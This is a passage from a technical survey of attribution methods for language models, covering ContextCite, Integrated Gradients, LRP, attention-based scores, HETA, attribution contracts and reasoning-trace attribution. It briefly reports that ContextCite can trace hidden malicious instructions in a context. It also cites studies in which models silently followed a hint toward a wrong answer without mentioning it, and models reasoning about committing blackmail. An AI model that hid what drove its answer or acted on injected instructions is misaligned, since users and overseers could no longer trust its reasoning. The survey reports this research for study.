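*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a common question about generated text, namely which sentences of the supplied context led the model to make a particular statement. The paper distinguishes these from the sentences that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a good causal score should still identify that sentence because it caused the error, even though it doesn't support the claim.

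ContextCite removes each sentence with probability one half, measures the probability of the original statement under the altered context, and converts it to log-odds, $y_j$. The vector $z_j$ has a 1 for each sentence kept in run $j$ and a 0 for each one removed. After $m$ such runs, ContextCite finds the scores $w$ by solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(y_j-b-w\cdot z_j\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

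The last term, known as a LASSO penalty, sets the weights of most sentences to exactly zero, which lets ContextCite score many sentences with few runs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, it used 32 altered contexts to score 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but sparse regression can do well if only a few sentences matter. To check this assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. Few sentences met this standard in both news summaries and question answering.

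In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and removing both lowered the log-odds by about as much as the two separate removals combined. A linear model works well when effects add up like this, but less well when sentences repeat the same fact. If two sentences state it, the model gives each about half the credit, which is better than leave-one-out, where both score zero. But if ten sentences state it, a random half of the context omits all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average. With 32 draws, ContextCite would probably measure no effect and score all ten at zero.

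Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a Wikipedia article, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarize. They measured how far the log-probability of a generated sentence fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scored sources, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient size and similarity of meaning, and more runs could improve it further. The second measure somewhat favours ContextCite, because its regression is trained to predict the effect of random removals.

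They also tried three uses:

- When Llama-3-8B judged whether its own answers were correct, it separated right from wrong answers better if it saw only the highest-scored sentences instead of the whole context.
- Answering again from only the highest-scored sources improved its results on two question-answering datasets.
- When someone had hidden malicious instructions in the context and they had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the instructions first more than 95% of the time.

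So input attribution can be useful for generated text, but these experiments mostly scored sentences, which are easier to interpret than tokens, and did not compute Shapley values.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A word can't change slightly, but a language model first converts each token into an embedding, and software can compute the gradient with respect to each number in it. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and sums over the embedding:

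$$\text{score}_i=\sum_d e_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{i,d}}.$$

$F$ is the output to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, and $e_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens. In a linear model, each score is exactly what the token adds to the output.

In a nonlinear model, the gradient can be zero at an important input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets a score of 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a prompt makes an answer almost certain, small changes to any token may barely change the answer's probability.

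Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the baseline in the example is 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. The proof assumes that $F$ has no jumps, but mixture-of-experts models can have them because they switch between sub-networks.

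Integrated Gradients scores satisfy completeness but can still differ from Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2 because the minimum stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

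A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough for most of their models, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise adding points until the scores sum to roughly the right total.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the paper that introduced integrated gradients, recommends an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. The paper acknowledges that this is not a valid input, but argues that zero is a natural limit for "no information" because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. The method also uses gradients at points between the baseline and the real word. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a straight line from "good" to the zero vector will almost certainly pass through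 no other word's embedding. The model never encountered these intermediate inputs in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes language.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a bent one that stays closer to real words. At each step, the method picks a real word near the current one and adjusts its embedding just enough that every coordinate keeps moving towards the baseline. Sanyal and Ren tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify sentiment on three datasets. For DistilBERT on short film-review excerpts, the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Removing the highest-scored 20% of words lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for ordinary Integrated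 Gradients.

The new path did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on longer IMDB film reviews. There, the points' distance from real words fell from 0.71 to below 0.49, but the scores got worse on all three removal tests, so staying near real words evidently isn't enough to improve the scores. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) argues that the bent path can still stray far from both endpoints, and proposes another path with the mask token as the baseline.

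Captum's tutorial applies the straight-line version to Llama 2 and the prompt about Dave's hobbies. The token "lives" gets the highest score, above his city and his occupation. The score alone doesn't show whether the model relies on that word or whether the score comes from points on the path that don't correspond to any word.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron passes its share, called relevance, to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

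$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\sum_k z_{kj}\bigr)}\,R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevance 6 and 2. Apart from the small effect of $\varepsilon$, the rule preserves total relevance, so the input scores sum to the output itself. Sarpong and Commey note that in simple networks with ReLU units and no bias terms, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

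Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, need further rules because their attention layers multiply two computed quantities. Each layer computes how much weight a token gives to the others and uses these weights to mix vectors called values. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It also adds a rule for the softmax, the function that makes the weights sum to 1. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Both methods take one forward pass and one modified backward pass, but they need a hand-written rule for every type of layer in the model.

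You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, a paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop, show that equal splitting can make the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Take $y=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y=24$. A program that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ first splits the 24 between the bracket and $x_3$, and then splits the bracket's 12. The scores are 6, 6 and 12. For $x_1(x_2x_3)$ they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and leave-one-out with zero as the replacement gives every input 24 either way. (Shapley values would give each 8.)

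You et al. then built two small digit-recognition networks that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1. In a normal transformer, softmax prevents this particular reordering, but these networks had no softmax, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is in practice.

A more realistic test used BERT classifiers on two sets of film reviews, the short SST sentences and the longer IMDB reviews. The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out. It also gives a removal score, which is higher when removing high-scored words changes the output and removing low-scored words does not.

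| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | -0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | -0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error in AttnLRP, because CP-LRP, which omits the rule, agrees better with leave-one-out. The evidence is convincing for SST but not for IMDB, where the two methods agree with leave-one-out almost equally well. Leave-one-out may also be a poor reference. Its removal scores on IMDB are far worse than those of both forms of LRP, perhaps because a long review repeats its verdict, so deleting any one word changes little. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence against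 AttnLRP. AttnLRP's dependence on the order of multiplication is a stronger objection, because it can be shown without a reference method.

### Attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores. Whenever a chat model generates a token, each of its attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) assigns weights to all the tokens so far, and these weights sum to 1. The simplest method averages them over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

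$$\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}_{i}.$$

Using attention weights as scores takes no extra runs of the model if the software has kept them. But after the first layer, the vector at each position already mixes information from several tokens, so a high weight on the position of "France" doesn't necessarily mean the model is using the word "France". Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. You et al. object that it still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, which do much of a transformer's computation.

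In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are unreliable as explanations. According to Bau Lab, they found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith reported the same year that attention weights help predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

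Neither result rules out attention as an attribution method. Gradients have faults too, so disagreement with them doesn't show which method is wrong. And even if other attention weights would have led to the same prediction, the model may still have relied on the weights it had. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in 2019, and You and colleagues say the reply clarifies when attention can be informative.

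Later work on text generation suggests that averaging over heads causes much of the problem. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) examined single heads in the related model Phi-3.5-mini as it answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words.

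The AT2 method replaces the plain average over attention heads with a weighted sum, using the weights that best predict the effect of removing random parts of the input. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 examples with 32 removals each), but only has to be done once per model. Each new explanation then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example with many runs, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. It also worked for tracing a reasoning model's final answer to its earlier written thoughts. Attention weights therefore carry information about which inputs matter, but in this case extracting it took thousands of removal experiments.

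### ReAGent and HETA

Most of these methods originated with classifiers. Two others were designed for models that generate text one token at a time, and each explains a single generated token.

ReAGent (Recursive Attribution Generator) avoids the gaps that deletion leaves in a prompt by putting plausible words in their place. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, describe the following loop:

1. Give every token before the target a random score.
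2. Pick 30% of these tokens at random and replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa, an encoder model trained to fill in blanks.
3. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls. Call this $\Delta p$.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower those of the others, both by $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$.
5. Convert the scores to positive numbers that sum to 1.
6. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the target is still among the model's three most likely next tokens, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

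For example, if the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, $\Delta p$ is 0.3, so before step 5 the replaced tokens' scores rise by 0.62 and the other tokens' scores fall by 0.62. This makes each replaced token's share about 3.4 times as large relative to the others. ReAGent needs only the target's probability and the model's top three candidates, not gradients or attention weights.

ReAGent's scores are positive and sum to 1, so they show each word's share of importance, not how much the probability changed. A word that made the target less likely gets a score near zero. If RoBERTa proposes the original word or a synonym as the replacement, the output hardly changes and the word looks unimportant even if it isn't. The published algorithm also checks the stopping condition before the first update, so when the target is easy to guess from almost any 30% of the text, ReAGent can stop immediately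 and return its random starting scores.

HETA (Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, requires full access to the model. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i).$$

- $M_i$ measures attention flow. It follows attention through the layers to the position that predicts the target, takes the size of the value vectors into account, and scales the results to sum to 1.
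- $S_i$ measures second-order sensitivity. It comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the embeddings change. The full table is too large to compute, so HETA estimates the relevant part by multiplying it with random vectors.
- $I_i$ measures information loss. HETA masks token $i$ and calculates how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original $p$ to the new $p_i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{p_i(w)}$, where $w$ runs over the vocabulary.

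By default, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. Pramanik and colleagues include second derivatives because a gradient can be zero at an input that matters. The second derivative helps at a peak, where the slope is zero but the function still curves. Where the function is flat, as at $x=2$ in the example Sundararajan and colleagues used, the second derivative is also zero, and only the masking term would detect the effect.

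The second-order term in Pramanik and colleagues' formula uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token's embedding to itself. It leaves out the second derivatives that link two different tokens, so it doesn't directly measure interactions between tokens, although they also present it as capturing them. An interaction like the one between "capital" and "France" could affect a token's score only indirectly.

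HETA multiplies by $M_i$, so a token that little attention flows from gets a low score even if masking it changes the output a lot. No term can be negative, so HETA can show that "not" mattered to an answer but not whether it made the answer more or less likely. The information term covers the whole vocabulary, so a word can score highly for shifting probability between "Rome" and "London" while the probability of "Paris" stays the same. Both papers report that their method beat its rivals on automated tests, but the value of those results depends on what the tests measure.

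### Access, runs and totals

The table compares the methods for $n$ input parts. ReAGent and HETA must be rerun for every token of a reply. The others can explain a whole reply at once, using its total log-probability or, for attention, an average over its tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Model runs per explanation | Do the scores sum to the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact | Output probabilities, or reply text and a scalarizer | $2^n$, fewer with sampling | Yes |
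| Leave-one-out | Same as SHAP | $n+1$ | Not in general |
| LIME | Same as SHAP | One per sampled prompt | Not in general |
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer | 32 or more | Not in general |
| Gradient times input | Model weights | One forward and one backward pass | Only in special cases, such as linear models with a zero baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | Model weights | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Yes, approximately |
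| AttnLRP | Model weights and a rule for each layer type | One forward and one modified backward pass | No, they sum to the output itself |
| Averaged attention | Attention weights | None beyond generating the reply | No |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training | No |
| ReAGent | Probability of the target token and the top three candidates | About two per round, plus RoBERTa | No, they sum to 1 |
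| HETA | Model weights | One masked run and several Hessian products per input token | No |

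## What a score explains when the output is a sequence

For generated text, "which input mattered?" can mean several things. Most of these methods can explain either one token of a reply or the whole reply, and they can score either the prompt alone or the prompt together with the reply so far. Users of text classifiers don't face these choices, because a classifier's output is never part of its input.

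### Three questions about one translation

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

- The score: the number to explain, such as a token's probability, log-probability or logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability).
- The conditions: what stays at its actual value throughout.
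- The output: one token, a passage or the whole reply.
- The generation process: for example left to right, or by diffusion, where a model starts from masked or noisy text and refines it over several rounds.
- The eligible features: the parts of the input that can receive a score.

Nguyen calls this set of five choices an attribution contract. In the paper's main example, the prompt is 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and the model replies "Le chien est noir." The table lists three questions one might ask about this reply.

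| Question | Number to explain | What stays fixed | What can receive a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token: what in the context made "noir" likely? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-only: what in the prompt made "noir" likely, given that the reply began "Le chien est"? | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Whole-span: what in the prompt made the whole sentence likely? | Log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt |

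For the next-token question, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because these words are probably followed by a French adjective. For the prompt-only question, most of it goes to "black". Both answers are correct. Fixed-output scoring answers the whole-span question. With Shapley values, a prompt word's whole-span score is the sum of its prompt-only scores across the output tokens, so "dog" can get credit for its effect on "chien".

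The prompt-only question keeps the words "Le chien est" fixed, but not the model's internal representations of them. Those representations also depend on the prompt, so removing "dog" from the prompt can change the representation of "chien". The scores attribute the effect of that change to the prompt.

Confusing these questions leads to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model's summary contains a false statement that isn't in the source document. A developer computes scores for the false words, finds that most of the credit went to the summary's preceding words, and concludes that the document played no part. But those scores apply only to the next-token question. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document. The mistake could lead the developer to change how the model generates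 text instead of looking for a confusing passage in the source.

### How much the choice changes the scores

Nguyen measured these effects with Integrated Gradients. The main model, a mixture-of-experts model called OLMoE-1B-7B, answered 120 short factual questions from Natural Questions Open in at most 16 tokens each. In attributions for the next token, the generated prefix received 29% of the total credit, the user's question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-format tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, which carries no content. In longer replies, the prefix might well receive more than 29%, because it would contain many more tokens than the question.

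Excluding the prefix removed its 29% share and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without the prefix had a rank correlation of 0.63, and on average only 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

The choice of number to explain mattered about as much. Input-token rankings based on the logit had a correlation of 0.57 with those based on the log-probability and 0.62 with those based on the probability. The lowest correlation, 0.47, was between probability and log-probability, even though their gradients rank the input tokens identically at any single point. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. The probability version therefore gives most weight to points where the output token is already likely. *Jacobian Scopes*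 (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose what to explain, with separate gradient methods for one token's logit, the whole next-token distribution and the model's certainty.

Nguyen also measured how far the scores fall short of completeness on this model. A router picks the sub-networks, or experts, that process each token. When its picks change along the path, the output jumps, which the gradients don't capture. On 60 of the questions, the median gap was 56% of the true change with 20 points along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had picked for the real input, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. However, the scores then leave out any influence a word has through the choice of experts.

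For comparison, Nguyen tried Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked text and has no such switching along the path. Its gap mostly shrank with more points. For the base version, the gap fell from 26% with 128 points to 18% with 256. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the generation process matters.

An incomplete explanation can still rank input tokens usefully. On OLMoE, removing input tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the explained tokens. Adding them in order of their scores beat random order for 78%. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with these results (-0.26 and -0.22).

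Nguyen did not test SHAP. The routing problem should not affect it, because SHAP compares complete runs of the model, and its scores add up whether the output changes smoothly or in jumps. The other findings are about choices that SHAP users must also make, but nobody can infer from Nguyen's correlations how much those choices would change SHAP's rankings.

### Why this token and not another

Even a clearly specified next-token score mixes several explanations. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest attribution to "from". That makes sense because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But this attribution doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which also end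 in "-ing".

A contrastive explanation scores the model's preference for the actual token $y_t$ over an alternative $y_f$, called the foil:

$$q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x).$$

Here $q$ is the logit and $x$ is the input. The word "dog" makes "barking" more likely than the foil "crying". If the foil is "walking" instead, the important word is "stop", which suggests that something unwelcome follows.

Yin and Neubig did this with gradients and with deletion, but it also works with Shapley values. Because Shapley values are additive, a word's contrastive score is its score for the actual token minus its score for the foil. In the capital of France example, "capital" scored 2.5 and "France" 5.5 for "Paris". Suppose the log-probability of "Lyon" is -11 with neither word, -11 with "capital" alone, -5 with "France" alone and -6 with both. Then "capital" scores -0.5 and "France" 5.5 for "Lyon", so the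 contrastive scores are 3 for "capital" and 0 for "France". "France" was the most important word for "Paris", but it has the same score for "Lyon", so the model's preference for "Paris" over "Lyon" comes from "capital".

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences in which grammar determines which word is relevant. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" instead of "herself". They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on 12 such patterns. Contrastive scores identified the relevant word more reliably overall, while ordinary scores were sometimes no better than random ones. Human readers benefited less. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had predicted, and were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

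Contrastive explanations need a sensible alternative to compare the output against, and multiple-choice questions supply one. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by whether it supports the correct or the incorrect option in puzzles that require chaining several facts. When the model answered correctly, support for the correct option came mostly from the facts in the chain leading to it. A three-paragraph reply has no obvious alternative, and comparing it with a different three-paragraph reply would again mix many differences into one score.

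### Arbitrary tokens, split words and sampled replies

Some generated tokens leave little to explain. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists 17 problems with attribution for generated text: six with test data, four with producing explanations and seven with evaluating them. Many also affect classifiers, such as deciding how high a score must be to count as important or what to put in place of a deleted word. Three are especially troublesome for generated text.

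Some next tokens have no particular explanation in the input. After "My grandmother is", the word "a" depends on little in the sentence besides its grammar. An attribution method will still return a score for every input word. Those scores may also pass a common test of faithfulness, in which the model gets only the high-scoring words and has to predict the same token. If the model would write "a" after almost any of the words, almost any set of scores will pass, even though none is informative. A reply contains many such tokens, and a total over the whole reply includes their scores.

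The second is that tokenizers split words, for example "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". Amara and colleagues suggest handling split words in the prompt by averaging the tokens' scores or treating the word as one player. But tokenizers also split the words of the reply. Once the model has written "Himal", the next token is almost certainly "ayas", so explaining "ayas" on its own gives little insight into why the model mentioned the mountains.

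The third is sampling. If the model draws a different token, the output to explain changes, and so do the scores. Amara and colleagues propose methods that explain the probabilities of all the likely next tokens instead of the one the model drew. Fixed-output scoring avoids the randomness by explaining only the reply the user saw.

### Influence that passes through earlier text

A low prompt-only score also doesn't prove that a part of the prompt didn't matter, because that part may have influenced the answer through text the model wrote earlier. Suppose a prompt says "Ann has 3 apples. Ben has 4 apples. Each apple costs 2 euros." and asks for the total price. The model writes "Together they have 7 apples", and then "The total is 14 euros". It can compute the 14 from the 7 and the price, without using the separate apple counts. If we hold the first sentence of the output fixed and explain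 only the "14", Ann's and Ben's apples may score close to zero, although the answer depends on them.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE takes any existing attribution method and applies it to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the reply so far. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. It then traces influence back to the prompt by multiplying the rescaled scores along each path.

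In the apple example, suppose "The total is 14 euros" takes 0.7 of its credit from "Together they have 7 apples" and 0.3 from the price. The sentence about 7 apples in turn takes 0.5 from Ann's apples and 0.5 from Ben's. CAGE then gives Ann's apples 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, Ben's 0.35 and the price 0.3. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would give all the credit to the price. For longer texts, one matrix formula covers all paths:

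$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of sentence $i$'s credit that comes directly from sentence $j$. $A^2$ adds the paths with one sentence in between, $A^3$ adds those with two, and so on. The sum of these powers is finite because later sentences can't influence earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with five base methods. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and measured the proportion of original sentences that received a fair share of the credit. CAGE did better than the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons. It raised the proportion from 0.19 to 0.44 with simple sentence removal on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151, with Integrated Gradients on the larger Llama model. This measure favours CAGE somewhat,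 because an even spread of credit scores higher and following more paths tends to spread credit out. But CAGE also did better in every comparison when they removed the highest-scored prompt sentences and measured how far the probability of the original output fell.

CAGE drops negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping them made the results unstable, because signs flip and cancel along the paths. CAGE also makes the simplifying assumption that influence flows in proportion. If a prompt sentence affected only the names in an intermediate step and the answer uses only the number from that step, CAGE still gives the prompt sentence credit for the answer.

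The gap grows in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's chatbot that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the message just before, which confirms a cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. The paper's method repeats the attribution for each important message until it reaches text the model didn't write, here the customer's health reason and user ID. On customer-service conversations from the TauBench benchmark, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over the two best attention-based methods. However, language models produced the reference answers, with some human checking, and the model that traced the sources was not the one that wrote the conversations. The result shows that the method can find where information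 came from, but not necessarily what caused the chatbot to write the sentence.

### Holding a reasoning trace fixed or regenerating it

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, so the apple problem is routine for them. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), which introduces a tracing method called FlashTrace, notes that existing attribution tools tend to credit the model's own intermediate steps instead of the original input.

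When the prompt is altered, one can either keep the trace fixed or have the model write a new one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents that act in several steps, using standard terms from causal inference. The direct effect of a step is how much the outcome changes when that step changes and all later steps stay fixed. The total effect also lets the later steps change. The difference between the two is the mediated effect, which passes through the later steps. In the apple example, removing Ann's apples has little direct effect on "14" but a large total effect, because the model cannot derive 7 in a new trace without them.

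With a fixed trace, each altered prompt takes only one pass through the model, and there is no random variation. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the log-probability of the stored trace and answer together, first with the original prompt and then with the chosen prompt tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens. Because the trace is now part of the output to explain, Ann's apples get credit for making "Together they have 7 apples" likely. But the answer may be only ten tokens out of a thousand, so the scores mostly explain the wording of the trace. Still, the scores often identify the right evidence. On 48 questions that require several facts from a set of documents, the highest-scored sentences, limited to 30% of the text, included every needed fact in 96% of cases with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85%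 and 75%, and the older AttnLRP did better than both, at 88%.

A fixed trace can also show when a model draws on the prompt. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed each part of the prompt and each step of the trace in turn and measured how the probability of every later step changed. The prompt mattered a lot at the start of the trace, then less, then more again somewhere between 50% and about 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think models return to the question at that point to check an answer they have found, but have not yet confirmed this.

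The main weakness of holding a trace fixed is that it can hide the influence a prompt has on the answer through the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) added hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", to multiple-choice questions. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they cut the trace off after each sentence, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Because the trace can lead the model to the hinted answer even without the hint, scoring the prompt with the complete trace held fixed could give the hint a low score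 for an answer it had caused.

How often this happens depends on the hint and the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the direct effect of hints from the effect that passes through the trace. The effect through the trace was larger in several cases for the professor's hint, and generally larger for a hint that marked the answer with black squares. The direct effect was usually larger for a hint hidden in metadata. Because of this variation, no simple correction can turn fixed-trace scores into total effects.

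A fixed trace can also contradict the altered prompt. If we delete "Ann has 3 apples" but keep a trace that mentions Ann's 3 apples, the model's input is a combination it would be unlikely to produce itself. Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they edited traces in which models reasoned about whether to commit blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from another trace had little effect on the outcome, while sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects.

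Regenerating the trace avoids both problems and measures the total effect. But the wording of the trace changes every time, so the value function can use only the answer. That works if the answer is a letter or a number, but an essay requires a scalarizer to compare texts. The value also becomes an average over many random traces, so exact Shapley values for a prompt with eight parts would take 25,600 traces at 100 per coalition. The scores would explain how likely the model is to give that answer to that prompt, not why it wrote the particular trace the user read.

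## What the mathematics guarantees

Shapley's theorem assumes that every coalition has one fixed value. Scoring a fixed output meets this assumption, but generating a new reply for each altered prompt does not.

### Random replies

Naudot and colleagues worked out which Shapley properties survive when replies are random. They compared four ways of scoring the parts of a prompt:

- Plain Shapley applies the usual formula and generates a new reply every time the formula needs a coalition's value, even if the same coalition came up before.
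- Cached Shapley generates one reply per coalition, stores its value and reuses it.
- The sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time and keeps everything outside the window in the prompt. A part's score is its average over the windows that contain it.
- Leave-one-out removes each part once from the full prompt.

A window of one part gives the same scores as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives ordinary Shapley values. The table shows which properties each variant has, according to the paper.

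| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Shapley | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

A prompt with two parts, $a$ and $b$, is enough to see why plain Shapley loses efficiency. The scores are

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12[v(a)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(ab)-v(b)],\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12[v(b)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(ab)-v(a)].$$

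In the sum, $v(a)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $v(b)$. These terms cancel and leave $v(ab)-v(\varnothing)$, as efficiency requires. But if the program generates a new reply each time it evaluates a coalition, the two values of $v(a)$ can differ. If the first is 0.8 and the second 0.6, and all other values stay the same, the scores sum to 0.1 too much. In longer prompts, the values of every coalition except the empty and the full one have to cancel in this way.

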